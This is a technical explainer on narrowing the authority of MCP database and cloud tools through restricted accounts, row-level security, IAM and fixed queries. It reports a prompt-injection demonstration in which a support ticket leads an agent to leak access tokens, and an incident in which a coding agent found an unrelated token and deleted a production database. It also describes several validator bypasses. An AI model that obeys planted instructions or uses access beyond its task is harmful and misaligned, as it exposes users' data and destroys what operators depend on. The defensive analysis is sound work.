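### Running the query in a read-only transaction

A transaction groups database operations so that they take effect together or not at all. In a read-only transaction, PostgreSQL refuses commands that change ordinary tables or the structure of the database, including commands inside functions. Because `record_view` tries to update the orders table, the agent's lookup through `order_summary` would fail, and the employee would get an error instead of an unnoticed change.

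PostgreSQL's *SET TRANSACTION* documentation describes a read-only transaction as "a high-level notion of read-only" that doesn't prevent all writes to disk. Such a transaction can still run a function that ends another session, because the function changes no table. It can also use the form of `COPY` that sends data to a program, because that counts as a read.

The server also has to keep the query inside the transaction. Anthropic published an example PostgreSQL server that started a read-only transaction, ran the model's query and then rolled back the transaction. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) explains that the server's database driver accepted several statements at once, so a query could end the read-only transaction and continue outside it, with all the permissions of the server's account.

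Datadog's fix sends each query as a prepared statement, a form in which PostgreSQL accepts only one statement, and discards the database connection after every call. Discarding the connection is necessary because the original server reused connections, so one call could change a setting, such as the query time limit, and cause other users' later queries to fail. Even with this fix, Datadog recommends a restricted account, but points out that it wouldn't have prevented this interference.

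An administrator can also make read-only transactions the default for an account. That protects against accidents, but as postgresqlco.nf's *default_transaction_read_only* notes, it isn't really a security setting because anyone can switch it off in their own session. An agent that can run any SQL could do the same.

### Using an account that can only read

The operator can instead give the server a database account that lacks permission to change anything. PostgreSQL checks the account's permissions whenever it runs a statement, however it is written and even if the server's own checks missed it. Supabase's read-only setting works this way.

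AWS calls a dedicated account with minimal privileges "the strongest control" for its PostgreSQL server. For read-only use, it recommends allowing the account to connect and to read only the schemas (named groups of tables) that the agent needs. It also recommends making the account's transactions read-only by default. The permissions provide most of the protection, since the agent could override the default.

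A restricted account can still change data through functions. PostgreSQL normally runs a function with the permissions of the account that called it, but a developer can make it run with its owner's permissions instead. If the shop's developer did this for `record_view`, an account with no write permission could still update an order by calling the function. A read-only transaction would stop that update, and the account's permissions would still apply if a query escaped the transaction, so the two limits work well together.

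Three queries in the shop show how the limits differ. The table leaves out SQLite's callback because SQLite has no stored functions like `record_view` and no separate user sessions.

| Limit | Viewing an order through `order_summary` | Reading the staff table | Ending another user's session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text matching | Allowed, including the hidden write | Allowed | Allowed unless the function is on a list of forbidden words |
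| Parsing with a list of permitted functions | Allowed unless the server also examines the view | Allowed unless the server also lists permitted tables | Refused |
| Read-only transaction | Refused because of the write | Allowed | Allowed if the account has permission |
| Read-only account | Refused unless `record_view` runs with its owner's permissions | Refused if the account has no access to that table | Allowed if the other session uses the same account |

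### When the check and the database disagree

Most of these failures happened because the server's check and the database interpreted a piece of text differently. One example is the server for Apache Doris, another analytics database. Its `exec_query` tool takes a query and, as a separate argument, the name of the database to run it in.

The Doris server verified the user's login, assigned a clearance level and checked the query before running it. But Akamai found that it didn't check the database name, which it placed in front of the query. The validator also examined only the first part of the combined text, while the database ran all of it. A caller could therefore get SQL past the validator by putting it in the name field. A user reviewing such a call might read the `query` argument carefully and find nothing wrong.

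*CVE-2025-66335*, Apache's advisory (Chen, 2026), lists version 0.6.1 as the first without the flaw. A second advisory, posted on a security mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026), describes a related problem in the same server. The server inserted a database name into a query about the database's structure, then ran that query without the caller's permissions. Version 0.6.1 also fixed this problem.

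Comments can cause the same kind of disagreement. AWS's *CVE-2026-85788* (2026) reports that comments within a query could get a forbidden statement past the read-only check in the AWS Labs server for MySQL. The bulletin doesn't explain how, but one possible cause is that MySQL executes the contents of certain comments, which a checker may ignore. AWS fixed the flaw in version 1.0.23.

A developer can reduce these disagreements by using the database's own parser, checking the exact text that the database will receive and refusing anything the parser can't handle. The server must also apply its rules to every part of the parser's output, which Postgres MCP Pro failed to do.

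### Why read-only access isn't least privilege

Even a read-only mode with no bugs would be a poor fit for the shop's support agent. The agent needs only two of the account's twenty combinations of table and operation. Read-only mode would let it read all five tables, including payments and staff records, but would block the update it needs to set the refund flag.

Turning off read-only mode to allow that update may restore all twenty. In the AWS Labs PostgreSQL server, for example, a single start-up option permits writes. The account's permissions still apply, but the option doesn't let an operator allow updates to only one table.

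Reading can also cause harm, since the agent may send what it reads elsewhere through another tool. Some reads expose further credentials. AWS warns that administrator accounts can read the PostgreSQL tables that store password data and the login details for connected databases.

A read-only mode also gives developers a reason to annotate `execute_sql` as read-only, so a query that gets past the server's check may run without an approval prompt.

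### Switches for kinds of statement

DuckDB, a database for analysing data, has an MCP extension with finer controls than a single read-only setting. DuckDB MCP's *Security Guide* describes separate `query` and `execute` tools. The `execute` tool, which can change things, is off by default. An operator who turns it on can set five switches:

| Switch | What it permits |
|---|---|
| `execute_allow_ddl` | Changing the database's structure, such as creating or deleting tables |
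| `execute_allow_dml` | Inserting, updating and deleting rows |
| `execute_allow_load` | Loading a library of program code |
| `execute_allow_attach` | Connecting another database |
| `execute_allow_set` | Changing settings, including security settings |

The last three stay off even after the operator enables `execute`. These defaults are sensible because the statements they block could let the agent reach things outside the database or weaken its other limits. For instance, a loaded library can contain any program.

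Each switch allows or blocks one kind of statement across all tables. To let the support agent flag an order, the operator would have to allow changes to rows in all five tables. With three kinds of change, that permits fifteen combinations of table and change when the agent needs only one. This is still better than unrestricted SQL, because the agent couldn't delete a whole table or load a library.

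Opening the database as read-only doesn't confine an agent using the `query` tool to that database, because DuckDB can also read data files named in a query. The extension also adds an SQL function that sends requests to the MCP server. When the operator requires a login, the extension disables this function because a query could use it to get around the login. The guide recommends turning off the general `query` tool where possible and publishing specific tools with fixed queries instead.

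### Folders, commands and web addresses

A filesystem server can restrict its tools to allowed folders. To enforce this, it has to find a file's real location before deciding whether to open it. Checking that the path starts with an allowed folder's name isn't enough, because the rest of the path can step up to a parent folder or pass through a symbolic link, a file that points to another location.

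AWS's *CVE-2026-4270* (2026) describes a flaw in a server that runs Amazon's cloud commands: callers could bypass the setting that restricts which local files the commands can use, and read other files on the machine. According to CVELogic's *amazon aws_api_mcp_server CVE Vulnerabilities (1)*, the server failed to protect an alternate path, and AWS fixed the flaw in version 1.3.9. As with SQL, an operating-system account that can't open the other files is a more dependable limit.

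Lists of allowed commands have similar problems. Cybersecurity Help's *SB2026033188* (2026) describes a flaw in how a program listed as AWS MCP Server handled its allowed commands, which let a remote attacker run any shell command. No patch was available when the bulletin appeared on March 31, 2026. The usual fix for this type of flaw is to start the permitted program directly with a list of arguments, so that no shell runs part of the text as a second command.

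A correctly enforced list can still be too broad. When DuckDB's extension acts as an MCP client, it starts only programs whose exact paths the operator has listed. The guide's example lists the Python interpreter. The list doesn't restrict a program's arguments, so the example appears to allow Python to run any script.

An operator must also make sure that a command check runs at all. AWS's *CVE-2026-16584* (2026) reports that the cloud command server loaded the data for its security policy at start-up. If loading failed, the server ran without checking requests against the policy until someone restarted it. A server that refuses requests when it can't load its policy avoids this problem.

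Tools that send web requests can use a list of allowed or forbidden addresses. Checking only the address as written may not show where the request will go, because a permitted site can redirect to another one and a domain name can resolve to a different machine by the time the tool connects. The tool should check the address it connects to and repeat the check after every redirect.

An address filter on one tool doesn't cover the others. Before version 1.1.7, the AWS Labs PostgreSQL server let queries call functions that open connections from the database's own machine. A filter on a separate web-request tool would not have applied to these connections. According to the HOL analysis, they could reach the internal service that gives a cloud machine information about itself, often including temporary credentials. Version 1.1.7 blocks that family of functions.

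### Are these just bugs that developers can patch?

Most of these flaws have fixes, and some arrived quickly. Zed, which maintains its own copy of Anthropic's example server, released a corrected version the day Datadog sent the patch. Apache patched the Doris server about a month after Akamai reported the problem. An operator could reasonably treat such flaws like those in other software and keep the server up to date.

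That works only if fixes reach users. A researcher first reported the flaw in Anthropic's server in November 2024, eight days after the server's release. Anthropic fixed the source code six months later and archived the project the same day, but never published the corrected package. In August 2025 people were still downloading the vulnerable version about 21,000 times a week. AWS Labs released the fixed version of its PostgreSQL server on June 25, 2026, but AWS didn't announce the flaw until September 4. An operator who updated only in response to security announcements would have run the vulnerable version for ten more weeks.

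How much an operator depends on such patches varies with where the limit is enforced. Text matching and parsing rely entirely on the server's interpretation of the query, so any SQL feature the developer overlooked can let a query bypass the limit. With SQLite's callback, the engine interprets the query, but the server must still apply the right rule to each action. The database enforces a read-only transaction, as long as the server prevents the query from closing the transaction. Account permissions don't depend on the server's interpretation of the query.

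AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026) reports that a query could run operating-system commands through the AWS Labs PostgreSQL server while the server was in its default read-only mode. This worked only on databases that customers ran themselves, and only if the server's database account was an administrator or had specific permission to start programs. With an ordinary account, the server would still have let the query through, but PostgreSQL would have refused to run the command. In its bulletin on the MySQL server, AWS describes read-only mode as a "best-effort safeguard" and the database user's permissions as the effective boundary.

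## Can the account behind the tool do the limiting instead?

Suppose the shop keeps `execute_sql`, but its database administrator creates a new account for the support agent with only these permissions:

```sql
GRANT SELECT ON orders TO support_agent;
GRANT UPDATE (refund_flag, refund_reason) ON orders TO support_agent;
```

The model can still write any query, but PostgreSQL will reject one that reads the staff table, changes a price or deletes an order. The account is allowed only two of the twenty combinations of table and operation, the same two that `get_order` and `flag_order` need, and it can update only two columns. A standing approval of `execute_sql` now grants far less unnecessary access.

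The case for accepting a generic tool is that an operator can reduce its authority, A(t), by restricting the credential behind it, without redesigning the tool. Unlike a narrow tool, a restricted account also limits what a bug or malicious update in the server could do.

In a security blog post on agents, AWS advises operators to assume that an agent can use every permission it has. Developers can list the operations an ordinary program will perform by reading its code, but an agent's code shows only which tools are available, because the model decides which to call during the task. AWS therefore recommends asking both what the job needs and how much damage the agent could do with its permissions if it acted outside that job.

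### Limiting rows as well as columns

The new account still covers every order. With `UPDATE orders SET refund_flag = TRUE`, the agent could flag all 10,000 at once. Row-level security, a feature of PostgreSQL and some other databases, can prevent this by attaching a condition to the table:

```sql
ALTER TABLE orders ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
CREATE POLICY own_cases ON orders
  USING (assigned_to = current_user);
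```

PostgreSQL then applies the condition to every query on the table. `current_user` is the name of the account running the query, so an account can see and change only orders whose `assigned_to` column contains its name. If an employee has 25 open cases, the query above flags at most 25 orders.

This works only if each employee's agent has its own database login. If the server uses one account for everybody, `current_user` is the same for every employee. Ordinary applications often get around this by storing the employee's name in a session setting, which the policy checks instead. That is unsafe with `execute_sql`, because the model could write a query that changes the setting to another employee's name.

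PostgreSQL also exempts some accounts from row-level security, including administrators, accounts with permission to bypass it and, normally, the table's owner. Views can bypass it too, because PostgreSQL by default reads the tables behind a view with the permissions of the view's owner. An agent with access to `order_summary` might therefore see every order. *A deep dive into the keynote by Pedro Rodrigues*, a conference report from the Agentic AI Foundation, describes an agent that made this mistake when it created a view for a dashboard, exposing private user data to a role that shouldn't have had access.

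### One tool for all of AWS

The AWS API MCP Server relies mostly on the account behind it for protection. Its `call_aws` tool runs AWS command-line commands for any AWS service. The server accepts only valid AWS commands and blocks a few that would start other programs on the user's machine, but according to AWS's documentation, "IAM permissions remain the primary security control".

IAM, or Identity and Access Management, is the system AWS uses to decide what each identity may do. Its policies name actions and the resources they apply to. This statement allows an identity to download the shop's invoices from 2026:

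```json
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": "s3:GetObject",
  "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::shop-invoices/2026/*"
}
```

If the AWS identity behind `call_aws` doesn't have permission to delete a database, the model can still pass the tool a command to delete one, but AWS will reject it.

The server has two protective settings of its own. `READ_OPERATIONS_ONLY` rejects any command that isn't on a list of read operations. `REQUIRE_MUTATION_CONSENT` makes the server request the user's confirmation before running a command that isn't read-only, if the host supports such requests. Both were off by default in AWS's August 2025 documentation and still were a year later, in version 1.5.0.

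The server uses the machine's default AWS credentials unless the operator chooses others. If the defaults belong to an administrator, the model can use the tool to change or delete almost anything in the AWS account, and the host's approval prompt is the only safeguard.

The operator can also list commands that the server should block or run only after confirmation, but must write out each one exactly, so `aws iam delete-user` and `aws iam delete-role` need separate entries. Like a blocklist of SQL keywords, the list can become incomplete as AWS adds operations.

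IAM doesn't limit everything the server can do. The server runs on the user's machine with the user's operating-system permissions, which amount to a second backing credential. A command that only reads from AWS can still overwrite a local file. By default, the server restricts the file paths in a command to one working folder, but if a file in that folder refers to others elsewhere, the restriction doesn't cover them.

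Even a read-only IAM identity can be dangerous, because some read operations return credentials that work outside the server. AWS advises against connecting the server to sources of untrusted data, such as logs that contain raw text from users. Following this advice would rule out some of the troubleshooting that people want an agent for.

### Different permissions for a person and an agent

AWS now directs users to the AWS MCP Server, a newer server that AWS runs itself. According to AWS (2026), it became generally available on May 6, 2026. It also has a `call_aws` tool, which can perform any of more than 15,000 operations with the user's existing credentials. Another tool, `run_script`, runs Python that the model writes. These scripts have no network access, but they have the user's IAM permissions and can combine many AWS operations in one call.

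The managed server marks each request it forwards, so an administrator can write an IAM rule that applies only to requests made through MCP. For example, a developer could still delete files directly, while an agent using the same identity through this server could only read them.

These rules have to cover every operation that could cause the harm. In one example, AWS denies requests made through MCP to delete a stored object or a whole storage bucket. If the identity had permission to write objects, the agent could still replace an object with an empty one. As with SQL, a list of permitted operations would be safer.

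A request can also arrive without the mark if a coding agent with a shell runs the `aws` command directly. In its blog post on agents, AWS acknowledges this and recommends that developers route agents through MCP servers where possible. For an agent that bypasses them, the identity's ordinary permissions are again the main control.

Before a change to the managed server, administrators could restrict it by denying special permissions such as `aws-mcp:CallReadWriteTool`. These denials no longer have any effect, according to AWS's troubleshooting page. An administrator who hasn't rewritten them may believe that an agent can only read, when it can do whatever the user's other permissions allow.

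### A support ticket with instructions in it

Supabase hosts PostgreSQL databases, and its MCP server offers an `execute_sql` tool. In July 2025 General Analysis, an AI security company, used a constructed scenario to show how a customer's support ticket could lead an agent to disclose private data through that server. No real customer lost data in the demonstration.

*Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) summarises the attack. A customer files a ticket that contains instructions for an AI agent. A developer later asks the agent in Cursor to list the latest tickets. The agent reads the ticket and follows the instructions. It queries a private table of access tokens and posts the contents as a new message in the ticket, where the customer can read them.

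The agent's queries ran under `service_role`, a database role that row-level security doesn't restrict. The customer could write a ticket but couldn't read the token table, while the agent could do both.

Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (September 2025) responds that no customer had reported a data leak through MCP. It also denies that MCP bypasses row-level security, but adds that the server may run with higher privileges and did so in this case. These last two claims are compatible because the database correctly enforced its rules, which exempted the role the server was using.

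Supabase had already tried to make models resist planted instructions by wrapping query results in warnings and experimenting with classifiers that look for dangerous content. Its developers found that these measures reduced the risk but didn't eliminate it, and concluded that people should never connect an agent directly to production data. The post acknowledges that many people who build software with AI have no separate test database, so they would need to create one before they could follow this advice.

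The server has one setting that limits it to a single project and another that runs queries as a read-only database user. Each would have affected a different part of the attack:

| Limit | Reading the tokens | Posting them in the ticket |
|---|---|---|
| One project | Still possible, because the tickets and tokens were in the same database | Still possible |
| Read-only database user | Still possible | Blocked |
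| One project and read-only user | Still possible | Blocked |
| Account that can read only the tickets table | Blocked | Blocked |

Limiting the server to one project would have protected the developer's other projects, which the attack didn't touch. Read-only mode would have blocked the route the data took to the customer, as Willison points out. But the tokens would still have entered the model's context, and an agent with another tool for sending messages or web requests could have passed them on. Supabase's post describes prompt injection as the main concern even in read-only mode.

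The last row describes a custom account, not one of the two settings. That account would have been enough for the developer's request, which only required reading tickets, and with it the agent couldn't have obtained the tokens.

Supabase recommends both settings, but users have to turn them on. According to Supabase's current documentation, the server can reach all of a user's projects if the user doesn't choose one. The documentation is less strict about production than the 2025 post. It advises connecting an agent to a production project only when the task requires it, with both settings on, as few tools as possible and the narrowest query that answers the question.

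### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy, a programmer, named this kind of failure in 1988, using the example of a compiler that a company ran for its customers. The compiler had permission to write to a system folder, where it recorded usage statistics and the company kept its billing records. Customers could name a file for the compiler's debugging output. One customer named the billing file, and the compiler overwrote it, although the customer had no permission to write to that file.

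Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it used its own authority to carry out a request from someone who lacked that authority. An MCP server with a shared service account can do the same. Suppose the shop's manager and support employees all use one server with a full-rights database account. If a support employee asks the agent for everyone's salary, the database returns the salaries because the query comes from an account that is allowed to read the staff table.

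The usual remedy is for the server to act under the identity of the person making the request. The database can then refuse the support employee's query and allow the manager's. It also logs which person's account ran each query, which is harder to establish when everybody shares an account.

Acting under the user's identity wouldn't reliably have prevented the attack on Supabase's server, because a developer may be entitled to read the token table. The agent was a confused deputy, carrying out a customer's instructions with the developer's authority. If the developer had access to the table, checking the developer's permissions wouldn't block the attack.

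Hardy's preferred solution was to pass a permission along with the file name. The customer would give the compiler both, so the compiler could write its debugging output only where the customer could already write. If agents worked this way, a request to list tickets would come with permission to read tickets and nothing more. Instructions inside a ticket would carry no permission, so an agent that followed them couldn't read the token table.

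### How much does signing in narrow?

OAuth can do part of the limiting. When a user connects an application, the service issues a token that can carry scopes, which are named permissions such as reading orders. The service refuses requests outside those scopes, so a user could give an agent fewer permissions than their own account has. Some MCP servers also list different tools depending on the token's scopes.

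Signing in may do little to limit what the application can do. With the managed AWS server, AWS limits the application to the permissions the user already has, and administrators can restrict it further through IAM. But signing in doesn't reduce those permissions to the ones the current task needs. AWS also supports signing in as the root user, the identity that owns an AWS account and can do almost anything in it.

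The AWS tokens expire after an hour, and the application can renew its access for up to 12 hours without another sign-in. This is closer to least privilege than a permanent password, but an agent that finishes its task in ten minutes still has access for the rest of the session.

With Supabase, how far a user can limit access depends on how they connect. Some hosts require the user to register an OAuth application by hand. For those hosts, Supabase's documentation says to grant write access to every available scope, because the server doesn't yet support finer ones. A user who creates an access token for an automated job can limit it to one project and to the permissions that the enabled tools require.

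Even a narrow scope can allow more access than a single task needs. For example, a scope for writing to orders lasts as long as the token and normally covers every order, unless the database also applies row-level security.

### Permissions name operations, not purposes

The support agent's account is limited to two permissions and 25 orders, but it can still be misused. One customer's parcel is lost, and the employee asks the agent to flag the order for a refund. Another customer sends an email with planted instructions, and the agent flags that customer's order too. Both actions update the same column, under the same account, in rows that the account may change. The database allows both because it has no information about why the agent made them. If the column has a refund trigger, the second change also costs the shop money.

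An account can therefore limit the damage from a misled agent, but only to things the agent sometimes has good reason to do. How much that includes depends on how closely the account fits the task. Suppose the employee's own account can read orders, customers and products, and update orders and customers. The options for flagging refunds through `execute_sql` then compare as follows:

| Account | Combinations of table and operation | Excess for this task |
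|---|---|---|
| Shared service account with full rights | 20 | 18 |
| Employee's own account | 5 | 3 |
| Account created for this task | 2 | 0 |

The employee's account has more permissions than the task needs because the employee has other work to do. An administrator could create a separate account for each kind of task, but the agent would then need to use the right one each time. A single account for every task would need all the permissions that any of them requires.

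AWS's blog post describes a way to limit an account's access temporarily. A program requests short-lived credentials for an IAM role and attaches a session policy. The credentials allow only what the role and the session policy both permit. For example, a role with access to all of the shop's storage could supply credentials that only allow access to one folder of invoices for one hour.

AWS suggests doing this each time the agent calls a tool. That works for a narrow tool, such as one that fetches invoices, because it always needs the same permissions. But `call_aws` may need almost any permission, depending on the command, so a fixed session policy would be either too broad or too restrictive. Something has to choose a policy for each task. If the model chooses it after reading an attacker's text, the attacker can influence the choice.

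Session policies also require control over the agent's or server's code, so someone using Claude Code with a ready-made server can only choose an identity in advance. AWS reports that, without organisational controls, developers often choose an existing one, such as their own administrator credentials, a shared development role or even a production role. These identities have broad permissions because a person was expected to decide which to use and when.

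An organisation can rely less on developers' choices by attaching a permission boundary to a role, which limits what the role's other policies can grant. A boundary can stop every agent from deleting production databases, for example, but one that suits all of a company's agents will still allow more than most individual tasks need.

### A token for managing domain names

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, whose software helps car-rental businesses manage reservations. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion to April 24. PocketOS's founder, Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that Cursor was running Claude Opus 4.6 on a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate setup for testing.

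The agent ran into a credentials problem and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. It searched for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove domain names, but the token also let the agent delete the production volume with a single request, which Crane says took nine seconds.

The agent ran `curl` in a shell to send the request straight to Railway's API, as both Crane and Railway report. It didn't use an MCP server, so the case is evidence of what a generic shell tool can do with a broad token, whether or not the shell comes from an MCP server. Crane also criticises Railway's own MCP server for relying on the same permission system. Railway's Abdelwahab replies in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that this server offers a fixed set of tools, uses short-lived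 tokens and lets users choose which projects to connect.

Nobody had assigned the domain token to the agent. An operator could have restricted the account behind each of the agent's intended tools and still left this token where the shell could read it.

Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether a narrower token was available. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens couldn't be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab lists several types, including one that can be limited to a single environment in a single project, but concedes that the choice wasn't obvious when creating a token. The token in this case was the broadest type, with access to the whole account.

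A token limited to staging would have prevented the deletion, but it might not have worked for managing PocketOS's domain names if those belonged to production. The Daily WTF, a website about software failures, points out that even Railway's narrowest tokens allow any action within their environment. A token for changing production domains could therefore also delete production volumes. Crane could have followed the principle of least privilege as closely as Railway's tokens allowed and still lost the database.

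PocketOS first restored a three-month-old backup. Railway later recovered the missing data and changed its API so that volumes deleted through it remain recoverable for 48 hours, as volumes deleted from the dashboard already were. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) describes this as protection against runaway scripts and agents. The delay makes a broad token less destructive without narrowing what it permits. It wouldn't have helped in the Supabase demonstration, where the harm was that a customer could read the tokens.

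## How can tools be designed so that an approval stays narrow?

A restricted account applies the same limits to every query, whatever the task. A developer who knows the tasks in advance can also write the queries and let the model supply only a few values, which fits the limits more closely to each task.

### Fixed queries with bound values

The shop's developer could define `flag_order` like this:

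```json
{
  "name": "flag_order",
  "description": "Flag one of the employee's open cases for a refund",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 1 },
      "reason": {
        "type": "string",
        "enum": ["lost", "damaged", "duplicate", "late"]
      }
    },
    "required": ["order_id", "reason"],
    "additionalProperties": false
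  },
  "annotations": { "readOnlyHint": false, "idempotentHint": true }
}
```

The schema for `get_order` has only the order number. Each tool runs a statement that the developer wrote in advance:

```sql
-- get_order
SELECT id, status, total, refund_flag
FROM orders
WHERE id = $1 AND assigned_to = $2;

-- flag_order
UPDATE orders
SET refund_flag = TRUE, refund_reason = $3
WHERE id = $1 AND assigned_to = $2 AND refund_flag = FALSE;
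```

The server binds `$1` to the order number, `$2` to the employee's login name and `$3` to the reason. It sends these values separately from the statement, and PostgreSQL parses the statement before filling them in, so a value can't add a condition, name another table or start a second statement. If the model sends `4471 OR TRUE` as the order number, the call fails because that isn't an integer.

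A fixed SQL statement limits the tool to one operation on the tables and columns it names. It also makes the tool easier to test and run. In Microsoft's post on generated SQL, Jerry Nixon points out that a developer can test a fixed contract but can only try examples of the queries a model might write. An administrator can build an index for a query that always filters on the same columns. A newly generated query may not use the indexes, and may scan far more data than it needs and slow down a database that other systems share.

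### Values the model doesn't choose

The condition `assigned_to = $2` limits both tools to the employee's own cases. The server takes the login name from the employee's verified sign-in, and the schema has no argument that lets the model change it. An employee with 25 open cases can therefore reach only 25 of the shop's 10,000 orders, even if everyone's calls go through one shared database account. With `execute_sql`, a shared account made such a limit unsafe because the model could rewrite the setting that held the employee's name.

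If the developer had added an `employee` argument instead, the model could fill in a colleague's name, perhaps because a customer's email contained an instruction to do so. The same risk applies to an argument for any other value the server can look up itself, such as a price or the address for a refund.

The tools page of the Model Context Protocol specification has similar advice about handles, which are identifiers a tool returns for later calls, such as the ID of a shopping basket. Where users sign in, a handle is "a name, not a capability", so the server should check the caller's authorisation each time the model uses one. The server needs to make the same check when the model uses an order number.

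The developer can also limit the arguments that the model does supply. The `reason` argument accepts only four words. If it accepted any text, the model could copy in private data or planted instructions that another agent might later read from the order.

A cap on a number works the same way, but it applies to each call separately. Suppose the shop adds `refund_order(order_id, amount)` with a maximum of $50. With 25 open cases, a standing approval still lets the model pay out $1,250, or more if the tool can refund the same order twice. To cap the day's total, the server has to track how much it has already refunded that day.

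### Separate tools for separate effects

If each of the shop's operations has its own tool, the developer can truthfully mark `get_order` as read-only, and the employee can let it run freely while still approving each cancellation. If the developer instead combined the operations into `manage_order`, with an `action` argument that can be "get", "flag" or "cancel", the SQL could be just as fixed, but the tool would have the same labelling problem as `manage_files`.

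The last condition in the `flag_order` statement ensures that another call changes nothing once an order has a flag, so the tool's `idempotentHint` annotation can be true. The definition doesn't set `destructiveHint`, so a host should assume that it's true. The Model Context Protocol blog advises developers to set it to false for tools that only add things, but true is the safer value here if setting the flag triggers a refund.

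### A question that neither tool can answer

Suppose the manager asks which supplier's products customers complain about most. `get_order` can't answer this because it returns one order at a time, doesn't show the product and only covers the manager's own cases. The answer requires combining the orders and products tables.

The developer could write another narrow tool. A view can hold the query:

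```sql
CREATE VIEW flags_by_supplier AS
SELECT p.supplier, COUNT(*) AS flagged
FROM orders o
JOIN products p ON p.id = o.product_id
WHERE o.refund_flag = TRUE
GROUP BY p.supplier;
```

A tool that reads this view needs no arguments and gives access only to a short list of suppliers and totals. Its database account needs permission to read the view but not the two tables, because by default the view reads them with its owner's permissions. That default is useful here because the developer has chosen what the view reveals.

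But the manager has to wait for the developer, and next week's question may need another view. A colleague with database access could run the query by hand, which is reasonable for a question that comes up once a year. If new questions arrive every day, the shop could give the manager `execute_sql` with a restricted account, or use a server that builds queries from structured requests.

### Microsoft's query builder

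SQL MCP Server has the same seven tools whatever the size of the database, according to Microsoft's *Introducing SQL MCP Server* (2026). They describe the available data; create, read, update and delete records; calculate totals; and run stored procedures. An operator lists the tables, views and procedures ("entities") that the tools may use, and sets the operations and fields that each role may use.

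Suppose the manager returns to an earlier question, asking which customers have had more than three orders flagged. The model first calls `describe_entities`, which returns the entities, fields and operations open to the manager's role. This information comes from the server's configuration, so the call doesn't touch the database. The model then calls `aggregate_records` with these arguments:

```json
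{
  "entity": "Orders",
  "function": "count",
  "field": "*",
  "filter": "refund_flag eq true",
  "groupby": ["customer_id"],
  "having": { "gt": 3 }
}
```

The server checks the role's permissions and builds a query, which would look roughly like this:

```sql
SELECT [customer_id], COUNT(*)
FROM [dbo].[orders]
WHERE [refund_flag] = @param0
GROUP BY [customer_id]
HAVING COUNT(*) > @param1;
```

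The values `true` and `3` become the bound parameters `@param0` and `@param1`. The model supplies the entity, grouping and conditions but doesn't write any SQL. The same request always produces the same query.

With this design, the tools can't change the database's structure. Updates and deletions need a record's primary key, its unique identifier, so the model can't flag every order with one call. According to Microsoft's *Data manipulation language (DML) tools in SQL MCP Server*, `read_records` can't join tables. To answer the question about suppliers, an operator would have to add the view as an entity or write a stored procedure.

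The same `update_record` tool updates every entity, so a host that saves approvals by tool name can't separate flagging an order from changing a customer's address. A standing approval covers every update the role allows. The role therefore has to be narrow, much as the database account had to be for `execute_sql`, except that this server enforces the role's limits. An operator who wants separate approvals can write `flag_order` as a stored procedure and publish it as its own tool.

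The defaults also favour convenience. All seven tools start switched on, and an entity is available through MCP unless the operator excludes it. The switch for `delete_record` applies to the whole server, so the operator has to use role permissions to allow deletions from one table but not another. Microsoft's quick-start example lets the `anonymous` role perform every operation on a customers table. An automatic mode builds the configuration by inspecting the database at each start, so a new table could become available to agents after the next restart.

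The `filter` argument also reintroduces a small query language, in the style of OData, a standard for querying data over the web. It can combine conditions, such as a price above 10 and a category of books. A filter can't turn a read into a deletion, but it lets the model select any rows the role has permission to read.

A server must apply column permissions to filters as well as to results. Suppose a tool hides the salary column from its results but still lets a filter refer to it. The model could search for a named staff member with a salary above a chosen amount, see whether a row comes back, and halve the possible range with each call. Sixteen calls would identify any whole-dollar salary below $65,536.

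### Stored queries from Google and Apollo

Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases is closer to the shop's `get_order`. A developer writes the SQL in a configuration file and lists the parameters the model may fill in. According to Google's documentation, the developer can restrict parameters with lists of allowed or excluded values, text patterns, and minimum and maximum numbers. The developer can also mark a parameter as authenticated, so the server fills it in from the user's sign-in token and ignores any value in the request body.

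According to MCP Toolbox's *postgres-sql* page, bound values can't replace the name of a table or column. Developers who want the model to choose a table can use template parameters, which Toolbox pastes into the statement before the database parses it. Google warns that these are prone to SQL injection and recommends a list of allowed values, but its own example sets no such list for the table name. In the shop, a tool built this way could read any table the account can read, including the staff table, and the pasted text could add further SQL.

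Apollo's server uses GraphQL, a language in which a program names the fields it wants from an API. Apollo GraphQL's *Define MCP Tools* explains that the server turns each stored operation into a tool. When the model calls the tool, the server sends the stored operation with the values the model supplied. An operator can also fix a value in advance so the model can't choose it. The server marks tools that read data as read-only and tools that change data as destructive, based on the operation's type.

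Apollo's server publishes an input schema for each tool but doesn't enforce it for stored operations. The GraphQL service behind the server checks the values instead. That service can reject text where it expects a number, but the developer has to add any rule specific to the shop, such as a maximum refund, to the service.

Someone can also change a stored operation after the user has approved the tool. Apollo's server reloads edited operations while it's running, without comparing the old and new versions for security or requiring a new approval. If the host saves approvals by name, a standing approval of `GetOrder` carries over to the edited operation, even if a developer has changed it to return the customer's home address. Apollo recommends restricting who can edit the operations and reviewing the live tools after a change.

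The three products leave the model with different choices:

| | SQL MCP Server | Custom tool in MCP Toolbox | Stored operation in Apollo's server |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model chooses | Entity, fields, filter and values | Values, plus any template parameters | Values the operator hasn't fixed |
| What a standing approval covers | One kind of operation on every entity the role permits | One statement | One operation, including later edits |
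| Open-ended alternative | None for SQL | Ready-made tools that run any SQL | `execute`, which runs any permitted GraphQL operation |

Apollo's `execute` tool is available only if an operator enables it, and a setting can limit the types of operation it accepts. GitLab's *MCP GraphQL Integration*, a design for GraphQL tools, goes further. It requires operations to come from files that developers check when they build the software, and it rules out a query builder.

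### Tool lists that depend on the caller

A server can also leave a tool off the list for people who shouldn't use it. The July 2026 specification allows the list to vary with the authorisation on the request, so a server could return `get_order` and `flag_order` for a support employee's token and add `cancel_order` for a manager's. This matters most in hosts where a user can trust a whole server at once, because that approval then covers fewer tools.

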